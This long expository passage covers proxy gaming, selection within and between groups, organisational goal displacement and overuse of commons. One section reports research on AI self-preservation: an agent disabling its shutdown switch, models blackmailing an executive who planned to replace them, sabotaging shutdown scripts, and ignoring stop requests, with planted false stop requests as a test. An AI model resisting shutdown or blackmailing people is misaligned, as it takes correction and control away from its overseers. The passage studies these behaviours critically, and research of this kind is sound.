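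Pursuing a proxy that omits some of what the designer values may or may not be bad overall. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website recommends posts, and its designer values the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. The squares of the scores cannot total more than 100. The robot maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. If, for illustration, those two scores start at 2 each and the others at 6 each, the total is 16. As the robot shifts resources, the total can climb to 20, with all four scores at 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the robot continues. If no score can fall below zero, it stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

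The second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. The condition, called compactness, is that for any level of value, the set of affordable states at least that good is bounded, so a big enough change in any direction becomes either unaffordable or worse than that level. If compactness holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the human down to any given level of value, however low, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, at least one incomplete proxy escapes this result. The usual reason for compactness to hold is diminishing returns, since each further gain in revenue is worth less and costs more of everything else.

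*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that it is too weak to show that things get worse, because that depends on how low each valued quantity can fall. Suppose we value happiness x and beauty y equally, feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, a robot that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The total rises from 4 to about 4.25, though the maximum possible is about 6.64. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the same robot lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25.

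Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Every feasible state is then at least as good as that limit, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Yet proxies can fail even when the worst outcome is only moderately bad.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When this condition holds, the first result implies that a robot that maximises the proxy must leave us worse off than if it had done nothing. The technician's repairs meet the condition because they currently take five hours, the service is worth 25, and any day without repairs is worth nothing.

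Neth's objections seem right. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because accepting that losing an attribute entirely would be worse than the status quo means accepting most of what the argument is meant to prove. It is more useful as a prompt to ask what each target leaves out and whether we could bear to lose all of it. Neither version covers how long the damage takes. A real technician stops at twelve hours, and real agents often stop well before any attribute reaches its minimum.

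The remedies have the same weakness as the original measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot does no harm if it holds every missing attribute constant, and that it reaches the best outcome if the human also keeps changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that matter most and least at the time. Neth replies that a human who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. The more modest alternative is to stop when things get worse and look for a better target. That requires only a sense of whether life is improving, though people can misjudge this when the harm arrives late.

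### What keeps proxies honest

Proxies are hard to avoid. Officials in Hanoi could not count the city's living rats every week, and even a perfect census would not have shown which residents deserved the credit. John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises wherever rewards or survival depend on a proxy and the system is complex enough that the proxy can be raised without serving the goal. They stress that this pressure does not guarantee failure, and that "failure" may mean only a partial drift.

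Some proxies are hard to fake because the goal itself produces them. Others stay useful even when they inflate, as when all grades rise but better students still get higher ones. A principal may also tolerate some error if better information would cost more than it is worth. The strongest check in their account is pressure on the principal. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, employees may hang up early to fit in more. Revenue then falls, which gives managers a reason to change the target. A firm that never changes it may go bankrupt.

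Bankruptcy keeps a firm's internal targets tied to its profit, but profit is a proxy for what society wants from firms, and a polluter can be very profitable. Bankruptcy is also a weak check on organizations that cannot easily fail or that have come to put their own survival first.

Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated a population of competitors who care partly about the goal and partly about staying in the contest. Those who score badly on the proxy may drop out, and imitators of the winners replace them. Corruption in the model stops growing at a level that depends on how much the proxy reveals about the goal and how strongly people want to do their job well. Braganza represents the relationship between proxy and goal as an angle. At 60 degrees, work aimed purely at the proxy does half as much for the goal as work aimed at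 the goal itself. At 90 degrees it does nothing for the goal, and beyond that it does harm. Nobody has a way to measure this angle in a real hospital, so the simulation shows what could limit corruption but not how much of it to expect.

### A bank, a school system and a health service

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted its branches to sell each household eight products. Customers who choose to hold many accounts with one bank are usually good customers, so the number was a reasonable proxy until jobs depended on it. Staff then opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, after it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. A review found about 2 million possibly unauthorised accounts, which had brought in only about $2.4 million in fees, and the bank later raised the count to 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank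 paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations, and from 2018 until 2025 the Federal Reserve capped its size.

The harm was self-defeating because staff met their quotas by damaging the reputation of the bank that employed them, and thousands lost their jobs. John and colleagues attribute the fraud to excessive incentives. However, the case cannot show how common such outcomes are, because it is famous for going so wrong.

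Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for such cases systematically, using test results from Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained improbable runs of identical answers. They concluded that a teacher or administrator had cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating became more frequent when the stakes rose even slightly.

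In 2002 Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms under supervision to check the method. Scores fell by more than a full grade level in the classes it had flagged, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept them. So some of the improvement was real, and most teachers did not alter answers. But the 4 to 5% estimate is a minimum, and it excludes teachers who stayed within the rules but stopped teaching whatever the test did not cover.

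In the early 2000s, England's National Health Service set waiting-time targets for its hospitals, published the results and threatened to dismiss managers who missed their targets. The maximum wait for planned surgery was to fall from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected evidence of gaming. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit on a stay began only when the patient came in. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its own records, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This hospital's case fits the multitask model almost exactly, with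 follow-up care in place of repairs.

Bevan and Hood also reported large improvements. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, and by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. They could not tell how much of the progress was genuine, because nobody had properly audited the figures.

Carol Propper and colleagues studied that question in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010) by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such regime. Waiting times in England fell relative to Scotland's. They also compared hospitals within England and found no sign that hospitals had met the targets by neglecting less closely monitored work, or that patients left in worse health.

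Both studies can be right, because an average across hospitals can improve while one eye clinic does terrible harm. Waiting times were also a better target than accounts per household, because patients want shorter waits for their own sake, while Wells Fargo's customers had no comparable wish for an eighth product. English waits were so long that cutting them was worth a great deal. In the bonus formula, v was large and, in most hospitals, s seems to have been small.

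## Survival as a goal

A part of a system can come to put its own survival first without anyone choosing that goal, whereas government officials chose the waiting-time targets for England's hospitals and executives chose the quota of eight products at Wells Fargo. This can happen because selection removes the parts that don't put survival first, because the people who staff the part would lose by its closure, or because a part that can plan works out that it has to exist to achieve anything else. These processes can occur separately. Selection can produce this behaviour in a tumour cell, which has no interests or plans, and an AI agent can arrive at it by planning, without a salary to lose. Evidence that one process is at work is therefore weak evidence for the others.

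A part's efforts to survive often help the whole system, since a hospital that closes can't treat patients. They do damage when what keeps the part going differs from what the larger system needs from it.

### Selection within groups and between them

Natural selection requires only that members of a population have heritable differences that affect how well they survive or reproduce. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, note that selection can act at several levels at once. Traits that help a part persist will spread among the parts, whether or not they help the larger system. But larger systems compete too, and a group whose members damage it may lose to one whose members don't.

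George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that keeps these two effects apart. For a population divided into groups of equal size, it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the share of cooperators in a group and w is the number of offspring per member. A bar marks an average over the whole population, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring per member, so it measures selection between groups. The last term multiplies the change in each group's share of cooperators by the group's offspring per member and averages the results. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, this term measures selection within groups.

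Suppose one group of ten animals has 80% cooperators and another has 20%. If a fraction p of a group cooperates, each cooperator leaves 4p offspring and each defector leaves 1 + 4p, because everyone benefits from the cooperators' work but defectors avoid the effort.

| | Group with 80% cooperators | Group with 20% cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
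| Offspring per cooperator | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.72 on average |
| Offspring per defector | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.28 on average |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 25.6 of 34 (75%) | 1.6 of 16 (10%) | 27.2 of 50 (54%) |

Defectors out-reproduce cooperators in both groups, so the cooperators' share of each group falls. Their share of the total population still rises, because the group with more cooperators produces more than twice as many offspring as the other.

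In the equation, w is 3.4 in one group and 1.6 in the other, and averages 2.5. Each group's w differs from the average by 0.9 and its z by 0.3, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Within the groups, the share of cooperators falls by 0.047 and 0.1, and multiplying each change by that group's w gives −0.16 in both cases. Adding −0.16 to the covariance gives 0.11. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.044, so the overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 54.4%.

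If all 20 animals lived in a single group, there would be no selection between groups, and cooperators would fall from 50% to 40% in one generation. With two groups that never mix, the cooperators' overall share peaks at 59% after two generations but falls to about 45% by the fifth, because defectors take over the group that produces most of the offspring. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps creating groups that differ in their share of cooperators, or keeps removing the groups that defectors have taken over.

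The equation applies to any kind of copying, including firms imitating a competitor and users of AI assistants imitating one another. It is true by arithmetic, so only measurement can show which effect is larger in a real case.

### Hens in cages

Poultry breeders face this problem in practice. Hens that share a cage may peck one another, sometimes to death, so a breeder who keeps the best layers may be keeping the worst bullies. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, separate a hen's inherited effect on her own result, D, from her inherited effect on each cage-mate's result, S. In a cage of n hens, her total effect is

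T = D + (n − 1)S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs a year than average but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 3 fewer. Her total effect is 10 − 24 = −14 eggs a year. A breeder who compares individual egg counts sees only her 10 extra eggs and breeds from her.

The poultry geneticist William Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported a programme that selected by cage instead. Starting in 1982, Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected the whole family. Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. The average hen survived 348 days of the year, up from 169, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since at their old rate they would have laid about 180 in 348 days.

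Muir also kept unselected hens in individual cages, where 9.1% died each year. The selected hens therefore survived as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone, and Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the birds' beaks. Muir was most surprised that most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Such fast improvement also calls for some caution, because the experiment had no unselected hens in shared cages and so can't rule out that a bad early year or better husbandry contributed to the drop in deaths.

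*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers bred two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks while restricting their food. They chose the parents of one line by each bird's effect on its own weight, and the parents of the other by each bird's total effect on weight, including its companions' weight. After 23 rounds of selection, the line chosen by total effect was gaining about half a gram per hatch. The line chosen by individual effect had gained nothing, and more of its birds were dying.

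Ellen and colleagues point out that selecting whole groups is efficient only when group members are sufficiently related, and that breeding from a few families increases inbreeding. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists conditions that favour group selection in nature: small groups of close relatives, little migration, and failed groups that die out completely. Most biologists think these conditions are rare, but a breeder can create them with cages and records. To create them among firms and agencies, somebody would have to close the ones that fail and stop their habits from spreading.

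### Cancer as selection inside the body

Evolution has made most of the body's cells highly cooperative. Some skin cells, for example, die on schedule after only a few weeks. But copying errors, sunlight and tobacco smoke change the DNA of individual cells, which pass the changes on when they divide. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster or survive longer than its neighbours therefore tends to spread, even if it harms the body.

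*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* notes that cancer cells rely on the work of normal cells, which is why the harm they do is self-defeating. Selection usually can't favour tumours that spare their host because, as Laplane and colleagues explain, cancer cells are not generally passed on to the next generation. A less harmful tumour would still die with its host, so the next person's tumour would not inherit its traits. The exceptions are a few cancers that spread between animals, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils transmit by biting.

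Selection among bodies has favoured defences against cancer, because people and animals that die of it before they reproduce leave no descendants. *Cancer across the tree of life* reports at least seven separate origins of complex multicellular life, each of which required some way to suppress cheating cells. One defence in humans depends on the gene TP53, which causes many cells with dangerous mutations to kill themselves. Many tumours grow from cells in which mutations have disabled this gene.

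The way bodies develop also reduces conflict among cells. Most animals grow from a single cell, so their cells start out with the same genes and have little to gain from competing. They also set aside the cells that become eggs or sperm, so a cheating skin cell can't reach the next generation. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals* that many organisms thrive without either arrangement. Some flatworms, for example, reproduce by tearing themselves in two. Other defences can evidently limit conflict among cells too.

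*Principles of cooperation across systems* adds that bodies suppress cheating only well enough and long enough to reach reproductive age. That fits the higher rate of cancer in old people, because selection among bodies is weak at that age.

Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, call this account of cancer an elegant framework but argue that the version centred on genes runs into empirical problems. Laplane and colleagues agree that mutations are not enough to cause cancer, since a mutant cell also needs the right surroundings. In the oesophagus, some mutations in the NOTCH1 gene help a cell's descendants spread but make cancer less likely.

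Cheating can also leave a cell worse off. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* explains that many genes for cooperation evolved from genes that once helped single cells cope with their environment. When food is short, healthy cells stop dividing to protect themselves, but cancer cells often keep dividing. Chemotherapy drugs attack dividing cells, so fasting before treatment might spare healthy cells more than cancer cells.

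### Goal displacement

People who work for an organisation may put its survival first because it pays them and they have given it years of their lives. The sociologist Robert Michels described this process in *Political Parties* (1911), using Germany's Social Democrats as his main example. The party hoped to overturn the existing order, and for that it needed paid officials, newspapers and large funds. Many of the officials were former workers who could not easily return to a factory, and bold action might have led the government to dissolve the party and seize its property. The officials grew cautious, and preserving the party became their goal rather than a means of overturning the existing order.

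In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war. Fear of a ban was probably part of the reason, but patriotism and fear of Russia would also explain the vote.

Robert Merton named "displacement of goals" in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), though he was writing about rules more than survival. An office needs staff who apply its rules reliably, so it trains and promotes people who do. They come to value the rules for their own sake and then apply them to cases the rule-makers didn't foresee. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who had piloted the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen US citizenship because the expedition to Antarctica had interrupted the required five years' residence. The case is closer to overspecification, since the officials weren't defending their office's existence, but here the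 staff narrowed the goal themselves.

### Beer's model

The British management theorist Stafford Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, tried to specify what any organisation needs in order to be viable, meaning capable of independent existence. Beer listed five subsystems, which in a manufacturing company might look like this:

- System One does the work. It consists of units, such as factories, that could each survive alone.
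- System Two keeps the units from disrupting one another, as a scheduling office does.
- System Three manages the company's present operations.
- System Four looks outward and plans ahead.
- System Five sets policy and decides what business the company is in.

In his earlier book *Brain of the Firm*, Beer combined this model with an idea from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. Living things continually produce themselves and hold their own organisation steady, which Maturana called autopoiesis. Beer then argued in three steps:

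1. A viable system produces itself.
2. Only the whole system and the units in System One have this capacity, because only they could exist independently.
3. If System Two, Three, Four or Five starts to produce itself, it threatens the viability of the whole. Beer called this "pathological autopoiesis".

A scheduling office exists to serve the factories. It becomes pathological when it pursues its own survival instead, for example by scheduling meetings about scheduling, hiring people to attend them and resisting any software that would make it unnecessary. Beer thought such an office could even finance itself through corruption, and that investigators who focused on the bribes would miss the structure the bribes paid for.

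Beer had in mind Project Cybersyn, a computer-aided system for managing state-owned industry that he worked on for Salvador Allende's government in Chile from 1971 to 1973. Officials welcomed some components, such as the operations room, rejected others as exaggerated and ignored the rest. Beer concluded that the bureaucracy was adopting pieces of the plan to avoid changing its own organisation. He also thought that the bureaucracy's main strength was delay, because reformers run out of energy.

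That may be what happened, but officials can also reject parts of a consultant's plan because they think those parts are bad. Beer wrote that all the governments he had studied were pathological in all four of the subsystems that should not sustain themselves. If every government has this condition, finding it in one doesn't show whether that government will damage its country more than another would. *The Viable System Model* also concedes that observers attribute purposes to a system, and that a health service seems to have as many purposes as interests involved in it.

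The most useful part of Beer's argument is the distinction between parts that could exist on their own and parts that make sense only as services. According to Corfield (2023), in *Stafford Beer*, Beer held that a viable system should give its parts as much autonomy as it can without threatening the whole, so the distinction doesn't imply that head office should control everything. Yolles (2007), in *The Pathologies of Social Collectives*, claims that many organisations work for themselves against the society around them. This claim comes from a theoretical model, so it gives little idea of how many do.

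### A charity that achieved its goal

An organisation that has achieved its purpose is a good test of whether survival has become a goal in itself, because it no longer needs to survive to serve that purpose. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its March of Dimes campaigns collected small donations from millions of Americans. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine research and for the 1954 trial, in which about 1.8 million children took part. The trial succeeded, and polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

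The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), before the foundation had settled on a new purpose. He expected it to find one, largely because many volunteers already valued it as more than a polio charity. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, and it still exists as the March of Dimes.

Michels's theory fits what the foundation did after the vaccine better than what it did before. Leaders who cared most about the foundation's survival would have had reason to go slowly on a vaccine, but they moved quickly. They kept the organisation going afterwards, but Sills distinguished this "succession of goals" from displacement because the old goal had been met, not sacrificed. Whether the change harmed anyone depends on what donors would otherwise have done with their money. A national network of experienced fundraisers is expensive to build,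 and closing it would have wasted some of that investment.

Other organisations have adapted less impressively. The Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost much of its purpose as Social Security grew. Sheldon Messinger reported in 1955 that its remaining leaders were raising money by selling vitamins. Both cases come from organisations that lasted long enough for a sociologist to study them, and charities that closed when their work was done are much easier to overlook.

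### How often organisations die

Counting deaths avoids some of this bias. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman traced 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed 50 years later. Companies disappear much faster. *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, covers more than 25,000 publicly traded American companies and finds that about half disappear within roughly ten years, whatever their age. At that rate, only about 3% would last 50 years.

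The gap in survival between government agencies and companies is smaller than it looks. Many of the vanished companies merged with others, so their factories and staff carried on under a new name. Kaufman compared only two dates, 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed between them. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had gone by the end of that period. He also found that agencies were more likely to close when political control changed hands, so their survival may depend more on politicians than on performance.

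An organisation's long life is also poor evidence that its goals have been displaced. A weather service may be a century old because people still need forecasts. To show that an agency has put survival first, a researcher would have to find decisions in which survival and purpose conflicted and check which the agency chose, as with the foundation and the vaccine. The death rates show only how far an organisation can choose survival without anyone stopping it.

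### When competition corrects the problem

Economists typically reply to Michels and Beer that a firm whose staff put their own interests ahead of its customers' will lose those customers and close, and better firms will replace it. In terms of Price's equation, selection between firms counteracts the spread of selfishness within them. The high failure rate among companies somewhat supports this reply.

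It holds only if customers can judge what they are getting and go elsewhere. The people harmed must also be the customers, rather than bystanders such as a polluter's neighbours, and failing firms must be allowed to close before the damage spreads.

England's hospitals provide unusually good evidence on the first condition. In the 1990s they competed for contracts on price, and buyers could observe waiting times but knew little about the quality of treatment. *Competition and Quality* (2008), by Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage, found that hospitals with more rivals cut their waiting times but had higher death rates after heart attacks. In 2006 the government reintroduced competition, this time with fixed prices, better information and a right for patients to choose their hospital. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper, found that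 death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

Hospitals faced a real threat to their income in both periods. In the 1990s, that threat pushed managers to focus on what buyers could see, even though patients' lives depended on aspects of care that were hidden from buyers. More pressure to survive therefore does good only when survival depends on serving the people the organisation exists for.

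### Survival as a means to other ends

An agent might also protect itself purely as a result of reasoning about its task. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It rests on five premises, some of which they leave implicit:

1. The agent has a goal that concerns the future.
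2. The goal is more likely to come about if the agent keeps running, with the same goal, than if it stops.
3. The agent can recognise this and act on it.
4. It has some way of staying on that costs less, by its own measure, than it gains.
5. It has no other goal that outweighs the gain, such as obeying its operators.

If all five are true, the agent will try to keep itself running, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. Besides self-preservation, his list of intermediate goals includes keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

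Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 100 points and will certainly finish if nobody interferes. There is a 10% chance that its operator will switch it off first, and the effort of disabling the switch would subtract 2 points. The agent expects 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 98 if it disables it. But if a replacement would finish the job 95% of the time after a shutdown, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 + 9.5 = 99.5 points, so the agent has no reason to disable it. In the original case, a penalty of more than 8 points for tampering would also have removed that reason.

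The second premise is therefore weaker for current AI systems than for people. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and ending one may make little difference to any goal they share. The first premise is doubtful for a model that answers a single question and stronger for an agent that works on a project for days. Developers are trying to make the fifth premise false by training models to accept interruption, and Omohundro expected these drives to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The strength of that training is difficult to get right, because an agent that gets too much reward for being switched off may try to cause its own shutdown.

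Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The intuition is that shutdown leaves an agent one possible outcome, while staying on leaves it many. If staying on allows ten outcomes and the agent's preferences among all eleven are random, its favourite will require staying on in ten cases out of eleven. But training doesn't pick goals at random, and trained models are not perfect maximisers, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a real model will avoid shutdown.

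An agent that blocks its own shutdown advances its own goal but damages its operators' ability to correct mistakes. This may eventually be self-defeating if the agent's goal depends on those operators keeping the data centre running. Otherwise, the harm is an ordinary externality that falls on others.

### Tests on AI models

Recent test results vary widely with the setup. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 leading models as email assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the executive in as many as 96% of runs.

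*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak evidence of self-preservation. The model could protect its goal only through a harmful act, so it might have approached the scenario as a puzzle with one solution. Some models also justified their actions by citing their value to the company.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had AI models work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. In the full paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the highest sabotage rate for any model was 97%.

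Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied in July 2025 that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This is strong evidence that ambiguity explained much of the original result. The behaviour could still do harm, because people often give ambiguous instructions. Schlatter and colleagues also still found some resistance after making their own instructions more explicit.

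In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied another ambiguity, which is that an agent told to stop may not know whether the message came from its operator or from a stranger trying to disrupt its work. They inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and let the models check a digital signature to see whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

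In a smaller set of runs, they removed the signature check. They also hid false stop requests in files that the agents had to read, where obeying was the mistake. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
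| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests to stop when it could not check them, and none when it could, which looks like caution about impostors. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when its operator asked, but it also stopped for most of the impostors. A low rate of resistance therefore does not always mean that an agent is safer.

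In tests based on real programmers' conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of them. Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked for a delay because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". It treated a warning about its token budget, which limits how much text a model may process, as a reason to finish quickly.

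The models resisted least when the message told them the task had been cancelled. If they valued running for its own sake, cancelling the task should have made little difference. This fits agents that keep running in order to finish a job, which is the minimal version of Omohundro's argument. But a model that had only learned a habit of completing tasks, and had never reasoned about its own survival, would behave the same way. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the agents' stated reasons, and they caution that such reasons do not establish an agent's motivation.

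Training can also produce the language of self-preservation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. They then had it act as a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university keep the assistant available. It did not refuse or deceive anyone. Direct instructions can also affect behavior, as when AI agents drained a reserve after researchers told them to keep themselves running.

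*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that a model's choice to keep running in a shutdown test does not demonstrate a motive to survive. A better test would look for preparation, since an agent that reasoned as Omohundro and Bostrom describe might hide its abilities or gather resources long before anyone threatened to switch it off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that neither of the two self-preservation studies it reviewed looked for such preparation.

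## Overuse of shared resources

A firm or an AI agent that cares only about its own survival has good reason to conserve a stock it needs, such as water or fuel. That reason is weaker when other users can take whatever it leaves. A common-pool resource is a shared stock that is hard to keep users out of and in which each withdrawal leaves less for others. Examples include fisheries, pastures, the San Joaquin Valley's groundwater and, during a market panic, the supply of willing buyers.

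### Too many boats

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation of fisheries comes from the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means the value of the catch minus all the costs of catching it.

In an invented example, each boat on a fishing ground clears 12 − X thousand dollars a season, where X is the total number of boats. Six boats clear $6,000 each, or $36,000 together, which is the highest possible total. But a firm with x boats, whose rivals have R boats in total, earns x(12 − R − x) thousand dollars, which is greatest at x = (12 − R)/2. If each of n firms maximizes its own earnings in this way, each runs 12/(n + 1) boats and the whole fleet has 12n/(n + 1).

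| Separate firms | Boats per firm | Total boats | Return per boat | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | $4,000 | $32,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Each row is an equilibrium. With two firms, for example, one that cuts its fleet from four boats to three earns $15,000 instead of $16,000. An extra boat lowers the return on every other boat, but a firm counts that loss only on the boats it owns, so each firm counts a smaller share of the loss when there are more firms. In Gordon's case, which is the extreme one, anybody may bring a boat, and newcomers keep arriving until there are 12 boats and the return is zero. The crews still earn wages, but nobody is better off than they would have been ashore. A licence fee of $6,000 a boat would stop entry at six boats, and whoever collected the fee would receive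 the full $36,000.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the problem famous with the example of a pasture open to all. Like the growers on the canal, the herdsmen each bear only a fraction of the damage they do, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin credited the argument to William Forster Lloyd's lectures of the 1830s. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, say that Gordon had analysed the problem more completely before Hardin did.

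Hardin blamed overuse on free choice in a limited world and mostly recommended coercion. Karpoff (2021) calls this account conceptually flawed and contrasts it with the work of Gordon and other earlier economists, who had studied property rights. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop objected in 1975 that economists were confusing common property with resources open to anyone. Many real commons, unlike Hardin's open pasture, belong to a village that keeps strangers out and limits its own members' use.

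### Regrowth and patience

The boats in Gordon's problem waste money, while Hardin's cattle destroy the pasture. Which outcome occurs depends partly on how fast the resource regrows and how much its users care about the future. Economists represent this concern for the future with a discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. At a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar is worth 95 cents today if it arrives next year and about 60 cents if it arrives in ten years.

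Even a sole owner can destroy a resource out of impatience. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark pointed out that if whales multiply at 2% a year and a bank pays 5%, an owner who cares only about money may do best to kill all the whales and bank the proceeds, provided the last few are cheap to catch.

David Levhari and Leonard Mirman added rival users in *The Great Fish War* (1980). In a simple version of their model, the stock is a fraction of its natural size, and the fish left at the end of one season grow to the square root of that fraction by the next, so a quarter becomes a half. Each user values a given percentage increase in its catch equally, however large the catch already is. If the discount factor is δ and a = δ/2, then in equilibrium n users together leave this share of the fish in the water each season:

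share left = a / (a + n(1 − a))

The stock eventually settles at the same fraction of its natural size:

| Discount factor | One user | Two users | Five users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 48% | 31% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 14% | 6% |

Patient users leave roughly two to two and a half times as many fish in the water as impatient ones, because they want something to catch later. But a user who spares a fish gets back only part of what it grows into, since the others catch some of it. Five patient users therefore leave fewer fish than one impatient sole owner, and they catch about half as much each year as a patient sole owner would.

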